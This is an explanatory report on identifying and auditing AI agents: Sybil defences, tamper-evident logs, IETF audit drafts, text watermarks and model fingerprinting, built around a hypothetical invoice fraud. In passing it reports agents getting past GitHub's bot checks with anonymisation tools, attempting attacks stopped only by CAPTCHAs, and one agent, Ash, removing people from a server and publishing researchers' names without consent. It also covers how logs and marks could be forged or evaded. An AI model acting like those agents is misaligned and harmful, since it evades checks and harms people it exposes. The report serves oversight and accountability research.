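A large number of identities is weak evidence of a large number of participants. Moltbook, a discussion forum meant only for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. The figure doesn't show how many people or companies controlled them.

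### Issuers, costs and proof of a person

Douceur shows that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. For the invoice company, this authority could be a registry that finds out who controls each agent and allows one vote per controller. Certificates alone would not be enough, because the thief's six agents could each have a valid key and certificate. The registry would also have to notice if the thief set up six companies.

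Some systems implicitly depend on such an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the central allocation of addresses. A proposed internet privacy feature, unrelated to the storage network, would have removed much of that protection. GitHub accounts offer limited protection too. The Record reports that the agent in AISI's test used anonymisation tools to get past GitHub's bot checks.

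Another remedy is to make each identity cost something, such as computing time. In one of Douceur's designs, the party checking identities sends each applicant a random number y, and the applicant has to find values x and z for which

```
the last n bits of hash(x | y | z) are all zero
```

where "|" means joining the values together. The applicant can only try one combination after another, and each increase of n by one doubles the expected work. Checking the answer takes a single hash.

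The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and present ρ identities. All applicants also have to solve their puzzles simultaneously, since otherwise an attacker can solve them one after another and present any number of identities. Douceur considers both equal resources and simultaneous testing unrealistic in a large network.

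Fees have a similar weakness. At €1 per agent, the thief pays €6 for a majority that could be worth €4,800. At €1,000 per agent, the majority costs €6,000, which is more than the forged invoice would bring in, but the five honest agents have to pay €5,000 between them, and the thief can use the same six agents again for the next invoice.

Obstacles can still stop some attacks. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete the attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, it was mainly because of practical barriers, judging by their reasoning. In one run, Mythos 5 couldn't create a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a model that stops only because of a barrier may well continue where there isn't one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorised 90 papers, found that most proposed solutions tested applicants' resources and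 that there was no general solution.

Existing members could instead vouch for new ones, but then a few false identities can do much more damage. If the company accepts any agent that three others vouch for, a thief who gets three agents accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. False identities are also easier to obtain when members test newcomers at different times. Suppose 100 honest members do this, and a newcomer needs only five vouchers. Douceur shows that even one weak computer can obtain 20 identities by passing five members' tests under one name, the next five members' tests under another, and so on.

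A third approach is to require proof that a unique human stands behind each agent. The thief would then need six people to cast six votes. The company would have to count people rather than agents, because one person may have good reasons to run a thousand instances. Someone also has to check that each applicant hasn't registered before, so this remedy needs a trusted issuer as well. Douceur notes that establishing people's identities online generally depends on some contact in the physical world. Such checks also raise privacy objections, which the section on legal duties covers.

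If GitHub had required proof of this kind, it might have linked both of the Mythos 5 agent's accounts to the same person at AISI, and Demir could have discounted the second one. But a thief could pay six people to register, or steal their credentials. The proof also doesn't show whose instructions an agent is following. Ash had a real and unique owner throughout, but still removed people from the server because of a list someone else had written.

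On Moltbook the problem is reversed, because readers want to know whether a post came from an agent or a person. Proving that a unique human is behind an account can't settle this, since a person who runs an agent would pass the check and could also post with the agent's login. The distinction between the two isn't always clear, either. In Shapira and colleagues' study, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the researchers had to install Moltbook access by hand. Yet one agent, Ash, posted a document there on its own initiative, naming six researchers without their consent. To tell such a post from one a person dictated, an auditor would need the harness's record of what prompted it.

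## Audit records that name the actor and reveal alteration

A harness's record can show what prompted an action only if it contains the right fields and nobody has secretly changed it. Records often meet neither condition. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks for evaluating or overseeing agents, and found that only two protected their records against undetected changes.

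### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to deliver, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with the rules, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record, and each property has two measures.

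| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as approvals and retries, that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
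| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A log can do well on one of the first pair of measures and badly on the other, so both are needed. Suppose the invoice run involves ten relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, but every entry contains only "tool called". The log covers 100% of the actions but is nearly useless. A log with full entries for only five of the actions would describe those well but leave out the other half.

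Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around an action. If Reviewer had first rejected the forged invoice, and approved it only after the orchestrator reworded the request, a log that kept only the approval would make the payment look routine. Gaps are also hard to interpret, because a missing approval phase could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but consider the problem unsolved.

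The same difficulty affects the other shares in the table. To calculate what share of actions a log contains, a company has to know the total number of actions, which it can't get from the log. It can count them in a test run, but in normal operation it would need outside records, such as the bank's list of transfers.

Nian and colleagues call a run "auditable" if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen for that deployment. The other three (delay, average chain length and verification time) describe how convenient the audit will be. The researchers give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so one company could call its agents auditable based on a log that another company would reject.

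### What one missing field does

Suppose the invoice company has a rule that Payer may send money only after Reviewer has approved the payment. Its log contains these two entries:

```
09:05:40  invoice 17: approved
09:06:03  invoice 17: EUR 4800 sent by Payer
```

The log has no field for the approver. Reviewer, the orchestrator, or Payer itself may have approved the payment, so nobody can tell from this log whether Payer had the approval the rule requires.

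Nian and colleagues generalise this to any rule that a program can check. Applying a rule π to a log L returns comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the log is not enough to decide whether the rule was followed. Let F be the set of fields that the rule requires. They prove that if any field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥. This follows directly because deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the relevant entries, even taken together, lack at least one.

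They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that recording more events in the same form won't help. If the entries don't name the approver, a million of them show no more about who approved an action than two do. The omission also affects every other rule that depends on the approver, such as a rule that no agent may approve its own work or that a human must approve payments above €4,000. A company can look for such gaps before any agent runs by listing the fields its rules mention and checking that the log has a place for each.

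The proposition is slightly too strong for some rules, because records that can't confirm compliance can still reveal a violation. If the only approval had come at 09:10, after the money left, an auditor could find a violation without knowing who gave the approval. A missing field is therefore more likely to stop an auditor from confirming compliance than from finding a violation. The proposition also doesn't cover rules that require judgement, such as "do not pay suspicious invoices", which Nian and colleagues leave for future research.

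### Three records in a chain

A better log for the same payment might contain these records:

```
e1  agent:        Reader
    instance:     reader/80407
    role:         extract invoice data
    principal:    finance-officer
    parent task:  weekly-payments/invoice-17
    action:       read account number ending 4471
    time:         2026-11-16 09:02:11

e2  agent:        Reviewer
    instance:     reviewer/80409
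    role:         approve payments
    principal:    finance-officer
    parent task:  weekly-payments/invoice-17
    action:       approved payment of EUR 4800
    time:         2026-11-16 09:05:40

e3  agent:        Payer
    instance:     payer/80412
    role:         send approved payments
    principal:    finance-officer
    parent task:  weekly-payments/invoice-17
    action:       sent EUR 4800 to account ending 4471
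    time:         2026-11-16 09:06:03
```

Record 2 names the approver, so an auditor can now check whether the approval rule was followed. The parent task connects the three records, and an auditor who collects everything under invoice 17 will notice that none of it came from Matcher. A real record would also need the model version, a reference to the token that authorised the action and a hash of the text the agent had read.

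These fields are worth little if someone can edit them afterwards. A hash chain makes editing detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

H is a hash function, e_i is record i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, so h_1 = H(h_0 || e_1), h_2 = H(h_1 || e_2) and h_3 = H(h_2 || e_3). The log stores each hash beside its record.

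Suppose that after the fraud someone changes the agent in record 2 from Reviewer to Matcher. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the beginning gets the stored value for h_1 but different values for h_2 and h_3. If the auditor instead checks each link separately, using the stored hashes, the result depends on how thorough the editor was:

| What the editor changes | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Stored h_3 matches an outsider's copy |
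|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | holds | breaks | holds | yes |
| Record 2 and h_2 | holds | holds | breaks | yes |
| Record 2, h_2 and h_3 | holds | holds | holds | no |

Replacing h_2 repairs the second link but breaks the third, because h_3 was computed from the old h_2. Replacing h_3 as well repairs the whole chain. The calculation involves no secret, so whoever controls the log can do this. An ordinary computer could recompute the hashes for a million later records in seconds. Without the last column, the altered log would pass every check.

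### Why someone else has to hold the latest hash

The company could send h_3 to its bank or an outside auditor soon after the payment. If someone later altered a record and rebuilt the chain, it would end in a different hash, and comparing that hash with h_3 would expose the change. The comparison would also expose an editor who deleted record 3 and left a shorter but valid chain. h_3 covers every record up to that point without revealing what the records contain. A recipient without the earlier hashes, though, could tell that something had changed but not which record.

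The hash protects the records only once it has left the company's control. If the company sends it hourly and the next one is due at 10:00, someone can still rewrite all three records at 09:30. Nian and colleagues similarly note that signing an old log protects it from then on but does not prove that nobody altered it earlier.

Signing the latest hash is the other common safeguard. An intruder who rebuilds the chain but lacks the signing key can't produce a valid signature for the new h_3. But an operator that holds the key can sign an altered version too. It could keep two signed versions and show one to its insurer and the other to a court. Nian and colleagues rank protection from level 0 (none) through level 1 (append-only storage) and level 2 (hash chains) to level 3 (signed records), which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. The levels don't depend on whether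 the operator holds the key or whether an outsider keeps a copy. In a dispute with the operator, a level 2 log whose hashes are held by a trusted outsider may be better evidence than a level 3 log that only the operator signed.

A chain cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. If Matcher's harness had recorded "account number matches supplier file" without making the comparison, the chain would still be intact. An unrecorded event would not break the chain either. To catch these problems, an auditor needs a record from a different source, such as the supplier file's access log.

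### What the experiments support

Nian and colleagues present evidence from before agents run, while they run, and after logs have gone missing. In all three studies, they used tools they had built themselves.

For the first stage, a program searched the source code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for known types of weakness. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. These results are uncertain because only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Nian and colleagues attribute most of those to the fact that OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the false-alarm rate may not apply to the six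 projects.

The scan also measured security rather than how much of an agent's behaviour an auditor could reconstruct from the projects' logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is plausible where an attacker could use the weakness to reach the log, but a tool can also accept a dangerous command and record it accurately. The scan does show that weaknesses which could undermine an audit are common in these projects.

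The second study tested Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. Aegis checks the call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records the tool's name, full input, output, time and the decision in signed entries linked by a hash chain. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this delay, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

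Nian and colleagues report that checking calls and protecting the records takes 8.3 milliseconds, but the steps they list as timed don't include signing or storing the record. The listed steps are extracting the text, sending it to the checker and back, classifying it and applying the rules. Signing usually takes well under a millisecond, so including it would probably not change the conclusion that the delay from keeping such records is acceptable.

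Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Because the attacks were curated, blocking them all is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle an attacker who had studied it. A more important limit for attribution is that its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation. In the invoice case, they would identify Payer but might not lead back through the orchestrator to the finance officer.

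The third study examined what an auditor can still learn when the log is gone. Its method places hidden statistical signals in each agent's text as the agent writes it. In systems of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the correct agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it scored only 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so the harder result is close to chance if the measure was simple accuracy. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure was stricter.

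These experiments show that some evidence of authorship can survive the loss of a log, but not that text can replace the log. If nobody recorded who approved a payment and the surviving text contains no trace of the approver, no later analysis can identify them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully audit any one system and tested no commercial products. They also propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would answer one question about each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Their sample answer to the sixth question for Aegis is that the system has no built-in recovery.

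### From audit records to transparency receipts

A company can arrange all of this for its own agents, but many disputes involve several companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents was at fault, but each company has only part of the evidence.

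The architecture, which they submitted as a draft to the IETF, uses four types of record. In the invoice case, they would be:

- an interaction record of the finance officer's request to pay the week's invoices;
- a delegation record of the orchestrator giving Payer authority for up to €5,000 per payment;
- an authorisation transition record for each change in permissions, for instance if the officer cancelled that authority;
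- an action record of the transfer, made at the point where it took effect.

A record would pass through several stages before it reached an auditor:

1. Each party records its own part. The bank records the order as it arrived, whatever Payer says it sent.
2. A trace identifier and a pointer to the preceding event travel with every request, in a web header or an access token. Auditors use them to join the parties' records.
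3. The party that makes a record can attach attestation evidence about the software that was running.
4. An auditing service, separate from the agents, puts the record into a standard form, signs it and stores it.
5. The service registers the record with a transparency log, an append-only register that shows every reader the same history. The log returns a signed receipt.
6. The auditor checks the record and its receipt, then compares the action with the user's request and the permissions in force at the time.

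The receipt serves the same purpose as the outsider's copy of h_3. Once the log has issued it, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed in that form when the service registered it. Attestation helps establish whether the record came from the software that supposedly made it. Kühlewind and Birkholz make both optional, so the evidence can be as strong as each deployment requires. To protect confidential text, the service could register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere.

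The draft's sample records show, perhaps unintentionally, why it treats permissions as changing over time. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user approves that permission at 10:02, replacing read-only access. The samples are illustrations and need not describe a single consistent run. If they did, the action record alone would look valid, but an auditor who replayed the permissions in order would find that the agent had acted two minutes before the user approved write access.

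An agent's records are stronger evidence when someone other than the agent keeps them. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself may produce useful data but can't give an outsider proof that the agent's operator can't deny. They allow each agent's operator to run its own store and exchange records with the other side, but note that this requires more trust in the operator. For the most demanding cases, they suggest registering records with several transparency logs and checking that the logs agree.

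They also list three problems the architecture doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among the operators of all the roles, and the behaviour of the model itself.

### The proposal's standing at the IETF

The work began in the IETF when Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "Birds of a Feather" session that would lead to a working group. IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes such a session as an initial discussion of a topic. Kühlewind listed only one entirely new element, a data model for the records. Everything else would adapt or extend existing standards, and Kühlewind named six groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal.

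Kühlewind filed the first version on 22 May 2026 and revised it twice that month. On 6 July the IETF changed the document's status to "Declined", with no reason listed in the document history.

The session took place four months later, at the IETF meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists it among the meeting's sessions on digital identity. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, specified that this was not a working group meeting, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Getting the session was progress, but it did not make the architecture a standard. The version of 7 September is still an individual draft, and it labels the field names in its examples as placeholders. It is also inconsistent about the subject of any token issued for a run, which is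 a human user in the text but the agent in the sample token.

Other drafts have been proposed for the same role. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes records and alerts for each session, along with a package of evidence for regulators. Under another individual draft submitted to the IETF, on delegation receipts, the user would sign a statement of what an agent may do and publish it in an append-only log before the agent starts. Only the user's key could sign the statement, so the operator could not invent broader permissions afterwards. An auditor would still need other records to learn what the agent did.

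### Formats already in use

Engineers already use formats for tracing a request through many programs, mainly to find faults and delays. W3C Trace Context passes each program an identifier for the whole request and another for the preceding step. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of logging tools, attaches these identifiers to timed records of each operation. With either, the invoice company could connect Reviewer's approval to Payer's transfer.

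| Format | What it would contribute to the invoice audit | What the auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | Identifiers that connect the steps of one payment | Who acted, for whom and with what permission |
| OpenTelemetry | Timed records of tool calls and other operations | A delegation chain and protection against editing |
| vCon | A standard record of a conversation | Proof of what the agents did outside the conversation |
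| W3C PROV | A description of how data, activities and agents relate, including who acted on whose behalf | Protection against editing and evidence that the description is true |
| SCITT | Signed statements with receipts from a transparency log | Agreed fields for agents, roles and permissions |

A trace identifier is a label, and any program that handles a request can copy or omit it. The pseudonymous developer r00t4dog (2026), in *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？*, warns that OpenTelemetry's context is suitable for connecting events but is neither authorisation nor tamper-proof evidence. In the tutorial's hypothetical example, a customer-service agent sends an email to the wrong address. The log contains only the prompt "process order 4821" and a line recording that a service account successfully sent an email, so it has the same gaps as the invoice company's finance-bot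 log.

Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of requests. That is enough to find a slow database, but it doesn't help an auditor if the request containing the forged invoice was discarded. Even a complete trace can omit what an auditor most wants to know because, as Nian and colleagues point out, traces record what each step did but not what it relied on. A trace might show that Reviewer approved the payment after Reader and Matcher had finished, but not whether Reviewer used anything from Matcher.

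Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore build on these formats. They treat Trace Context as a possible basis for joining records but say that it needs fields for identity, delegation and permissions. SCITT, an IETF project for tracking software and other products through their supply chains, would supply the receipts. The invoice company could already combine such parts for its own five agents and send its latest hash to an outsider. Joining its log with the bank's would also require the two companies to agree on what each field means. The proposed data model is meant to save every pair of companies from having to negotiate this.

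## Recovering the author when only the text survives

An audit record helps only investigators who have access to it. Suppose the five invoice agents each contribute a few paragraphs to a report on the week's payments, and the finance officer pastes the report into an email to the supplier. The log stays on the company's server. If the supplier later disputes the sentence "All account numbers match the supplier file", an investigator may have only the email, which doesn't show where one agent's text ends and the next one's begins.

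Operators can prepare for cases where only the text survives by having each agent embed a provenance signal, a statistical mark, in the text it writes. Without one, an investigator has to rely on the patterns of style and behaviour that models show naturally.

### A secret key for each agent

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), the method that *Auditable Agents* uses when the log is gone. It exploits the way a language model writes. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to come up. IET changes the scores slightly, in a way that depends on the agent:

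1. Each agent gets its own secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a registry of all the keys.
2. Before each token, the software running the model shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
3. It raises the scores at some positions in that order and lowers them at others. The model then draws a token as usual. After "the account number is", for example, Reviewer's key might slightly favour "correct" and Payer's "right".
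4. To check a text later, the auditor repeats the shuffle with every agent's key and looks up how strongly each key favoured each token. The true author's scores average above zero, and the other agents' scores average about zero.
5. The auditor averages each agent's scores over a sliding window of 64 tokens, which moves forward 16 tokens at a time.
6. At each position, the auditor calculates how far the leading agent is ahead of the runner-up, and adds up the deviations of this lead from its average. The point where the running total is furthest from zero is a possible change of author, and counts as one if the total exceeds a threshold. The auditor then repeats the search on the rest of the text.
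7. Each segment between two change points gets the name of the agent whose scores dominate it.

The auditor needs the text, the keys and each agent's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), but no logs, prompts or model weights.

### How much text an attribution needs

A single token is very weak evidence, because any agent might have written "correct". Suppose the true author's tokens score 0.3 higher on average than they do under another agent's key, and that the scores are independent with a variance of 1. An average over w tokens then has a variance of 1/w. The difference between two agents' averages has a variance of 2/w, so its standard error is √(2/w). Measured in standard errors, the gap between the true author and another agent is

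```
0.3 / √(2/w)  =  0.3 × √(w/2)
```

The table shows what this means for three lengths of text. The error rates assume that the averages follow a normal distribution.

| Tokens in the window | Gap in standard errors | Wrong agent chosen, out of two | Wrong agent chosen, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 25% | 52% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 7% | 18% |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The disputed sentence about account numbers is roughly ten tokens long, so an investigator who tested it alone would be wrong about half the time. If Matcher wrote the whole paragraph, the surrounding text makes up for the sentence's short length. But if Reader added that one sentence to Matcher's paragraph, the method would probably attribute it to Matcher. An approval such as "Invoice 17: approved" is also far too short to carry a readable mark, even though it may be the most important line in the exchange.

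The gap grows only with the square root of the length, so a mark half as strong needs four times as much text. The scores are also less independent than assumed. In the experiments, the shuffle depended on just one preceding token, so "number" got the same score every time it followed "account". A report that repeats "account number" twenty times therefore gives the auditor only one piece of evidence from that phrase.

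A longer window isn't always better, because it may cover text by several agents. With four agents working in a chain, Nian and colleagues measured accuracies of about 81% with 16-token windows, 86% with 64 and 84% with 128. At 256 tokens, two runs of the same test gave 77% and 64%.

### Results with and without the marks

The main experiments used teams of four, five and six agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Nian and colleagues joined the agents' replies end to end and tried to recover which agent wrote each token. IET was right for 82–87% of tokens, a result *Auditable Agents* also reports. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the unlabelled text and the number of speakers, were right for less than 33%. With four agents, random guessing would get 25%. Newer language models might do better, but the comparison at least shows that it wasn't obvious from reading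 the text which agent wrote what.

Other comparisons are closer. A statistical method that compares each passage with a typical example of each agent's text, without using any mark, reached 73–77%, which was 5–12 percentage points below IET. Existing watermarks, which mark text as coming from a particular model, reached 74–84% when each agent had a separate key, and the best of them was 2–7 points below IET. IET had a clearer advantage in recovering which agents followed one another, where its similarity to the true pattern was 0.91–0.95, compared with at most 0.83 for any other method.

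Nian and colleagues also tested whether the marks help find the agent that caused a failure, using transcripts from the Who&When benchmark, which records the agent responsible for each failed run. A Llama model read each transcript and named an agent. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model read the whole transcript at once, the procedure that worked best on intact transcripts.

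| Transcript | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 54% | 54% |
| Agents' names removed | 4% | 24% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 25% | 37% |

The score fell from 54% to 4% partly because the test replaced every agent's name with "Agent", which removed the right answer from the transcript. With two other procedures, the score was zero. The later score of 24% is about what guessing among four agents would give. Much of this recovery may come from giving the model names to choose from, and the experiment has no baseline to rule this out. The marks also barely helped the model find the step where things went wrong. It identified that step in 10% of the nameless transcripts without the marks and 11% with them.

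The result for scrambled boundaries looks more useful because the names were still available to both methods. With marks, however, one of the other procedures did better on scrambled transcripts (37%) than on intact ones (33%), which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

Marking the text did not significantly change how well the model solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Each test had only 100 problems, though, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

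### Cooperation, rewriting and forgery

IET works only for agents whose operators take part, and a thief has no reason to mark text. The software has to adjust the model's scores at every token, and when an agent uses a model on another company's computers, that company would usually have to make the adjustment. As described, the method always chooses one of the registered agents, so it would attribute an unmarked paragraph from an outside agent to a registered agent that didn't write it. An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum score before naming an agent.

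Registering agents that took no part in the conversation reduces accuracy only slightly. When Nian and colleagues added eight unused keys to a registry of four, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Ordinary editing lowered token accuracy modestly. Cutting a quarter of the text reduced it by 0.6%, translating the text into French and back by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text by 5.6%. In these tests the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended, so the losses would probably be larger in practice. A long segment can also lose much more of its mark than a short one before its label changes.

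Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting wears the mark away. Google similarly warns that the detector for its own watermark, SynthID Text, gives much lower confidence scores after a thorough rewrite. In the invoice case, an agent on the team might do the rewriting. If the orchestrator turned the agents' paragraphs into one summary, the summary would carry the orchestrator's mark. That mark would correctly identify which agent worded the summary, but it would hide which agent first claimed the numbers matched.

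Nobody has tested IET against forgery, which its designers place outside their scope. It may be vulnerable because, as with macaroons, the key that checks the evidence can also create it, so the auditor could write a paragraph in Reviewer's name. In the experiments, the agents' identifiers were consecutive numbers starting from 42, which is fine for measuring accuracy, but a real system would need keys that nobody could guess.

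### Marks for agents that act

Much of what agents produce isn't prose. *TRACE* (2026) proposes marking agents' actions instead, partly because the words carrying a watermark are largely lost when software turns an agent's output into tool calls. Payer's order consists of an amount, an account number and little else. It can be written correctly in only one way, and a watermark that changed a digit of the account number would send the money to the wrong place. Google reports a milder form of this problem with factual answers, where there is less room to vary the wording without losing accuracy.

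In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put an identifying mark in the short statements that agents write before they act, such as "I'll check the account first". Their system, DASMark, settles the action before one of two trained variants of the model writes the statement. The variants express the same decision in slightly different styles, A and B. Two consecutive statements encode one bit of the agent's identity, with A then B meaning 0 and B then A meaning 1. A classifier compares the two statements, which is more reliable than judging each one separately because a change in the agent's memory or instructions tends to shift the style of both.

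DASMark recovered an average of 94.8% of the embedded bits across three kinds of customer-service and business tasks, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary text watermark. Another method, which watermarks the agent's choice of actions, recovered every bit when the auditor had a record of the probabilities behind each choice. It recovered only 12–71% when the auditor had to estimate those probabilities afterwards, so it is unreliable when the log is lost.

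DASMark was less robust to changes in the text. After another model rewrote the statements, it recovered 58% of the bits in telecom tasks, where guessing would give 50%, and 88% in tasks using customer records. Zhong and colleagues report 95.2% under attack in their abstract, but their detailed results for rewriting, deletions and synonyms average about 79%. They leave identity forgery to future work.

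A few bits also can't distinguish many agents. Successful telecom tasks took about five steps, enough to encode two bits, which can distinguish four agents. Retail tasks took about 13 steps, enough for six bits and 64 agents. At 94.8% accuracy per bit, all six would be decoded correctly only about 73% of the time unless some were used to correct errors. Payer, which writes one statement and makes one payment, couldn't encode a single bit.

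### Writing style without a planted mark

Text without a watermark may still reveal which model wrote it. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of texts from five chat systems. Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, was enough to identify the source of 73.1%.

These habits also persist inside a multi-agent system. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had models from four companies analyse political statements under the same instructions, with all names removed. A small classifier trained on such analyses identified the source model with an F1 score of 0.98 on new statements, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. One clue was GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". Without examples, Claude identified the source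 about 70% of the time and Llama did no better than chance. With 40 examples, Claude reached 99.6%. An investigator with samples from each model could therefore probably match paragraphs to vendors if the invoice company's agents ran on models from different vendors. A classifier of this kind would give all five agents the same label if they ran on one model.

Older research found that models from the same family write alike. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT and davinci as having very similar fingerprints. Classifiers have since become better at telling related models apart. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports a classifier that distinguished GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's more than 97% of the time. Such results may not hold when the same models are used differently, because *Implicit Identity Technologies for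 LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that fingerprints are sensitive to the prompt and to the settings that control how the model selects words.

These fingerprints come from differences in training, so models trained in similar ways are harder to tell apart. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) identified which of six publicly available models wrote each text with 85% accuracy. They then trained three models of the same size on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two instances of Reviewer lack even this difference because they run on the same weights.

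An agent's instructions also leave a trace in its text, which can help distinguish it from another agent running on the same model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a "detective" model hold ordinary conversations with chatbots. From a few turns, a classifier correctly identified which of six models was behind a chatbot 98% of the time. It also distinguished the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss from the larger one with 95% accuracy.

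They also tested whether two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt (its standing instructions), using prompts that were not used to train the classifier. All the non-matching pairs shared a model, so only the prompts differed. The classifier scored the matching pair higher 77% of the time with one conversation per agent, and 94% of the time with 50. The test used only five new prompts, but the method also worked on real airline chatbots and, less well, on suspected scammers. The method was weaker but still worked when another model paraphrased every reply.

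Those percentages come from comparing pairs, and an investigator looking for one match among many candidates would face a harder problem. At one setting, the classifier caught 37% of true matches from single conversations and wrongly linked 9.5% of unrelated pairs. Comparing one suspicious conversation with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 95 false leads. With 50 conversations per agent, the classifier caught 76% of true matches and wrongly linked 7% of unrelated pairs.

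In the invoice case, this approach might distinguish Matcher from Reviewer, given enough text from both. It could not show which instance of Reviewer approved the payment. White and colleagues define two conversations as coming from the same agent if they share a model and prompt, so the classifier learns to ignore any difference between instances.

Style is also weak evidence of authorship when someone wants to mislead. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting can make classifiers attribute one model's text to another, so a match does not prove the source.

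### Fingerprints in what agents do

Models also differ in how they act. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of browser agents running on 14 models. A classifier given only this data reached F1 scores of up to 96% for individual models, although its weakest result was 45%. Random delays between actions made identification much harder until the researchers retrained the classifier on sessions with delays.

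The fingerprint depended on both the model and the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the classifier on the same models in a different harness, it did little better than chance. Training it on both harnesses brought the average F1 score back to 0.74–0.81. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) isolates the influence of the agent software by running three open-source web agents on the same model.

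*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used small tasks designed to reveal working habits to identify the model behind a coding agent. In one task, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent tries again or looks for a cause. In another, a test contradicts the written specification, and the agent must choose which to follow. From six such runs, the method picked the right one of 24 models 91–99% of the time, depending on the harness. The 24 included close relatives such as GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, so behaviour can distinguish versions of a model as well as model families.

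An investigator rarely knows whether the list of candidate models includes the true one. When Wang and colleagues included models for which they had no reference samples, the method correctly identified 71–76% of the known models and mistook 12–15% of the unknown ones for a known model. They did not test agents that switch between models during a task, or a provider that deliberately imitates another model's behaviour.

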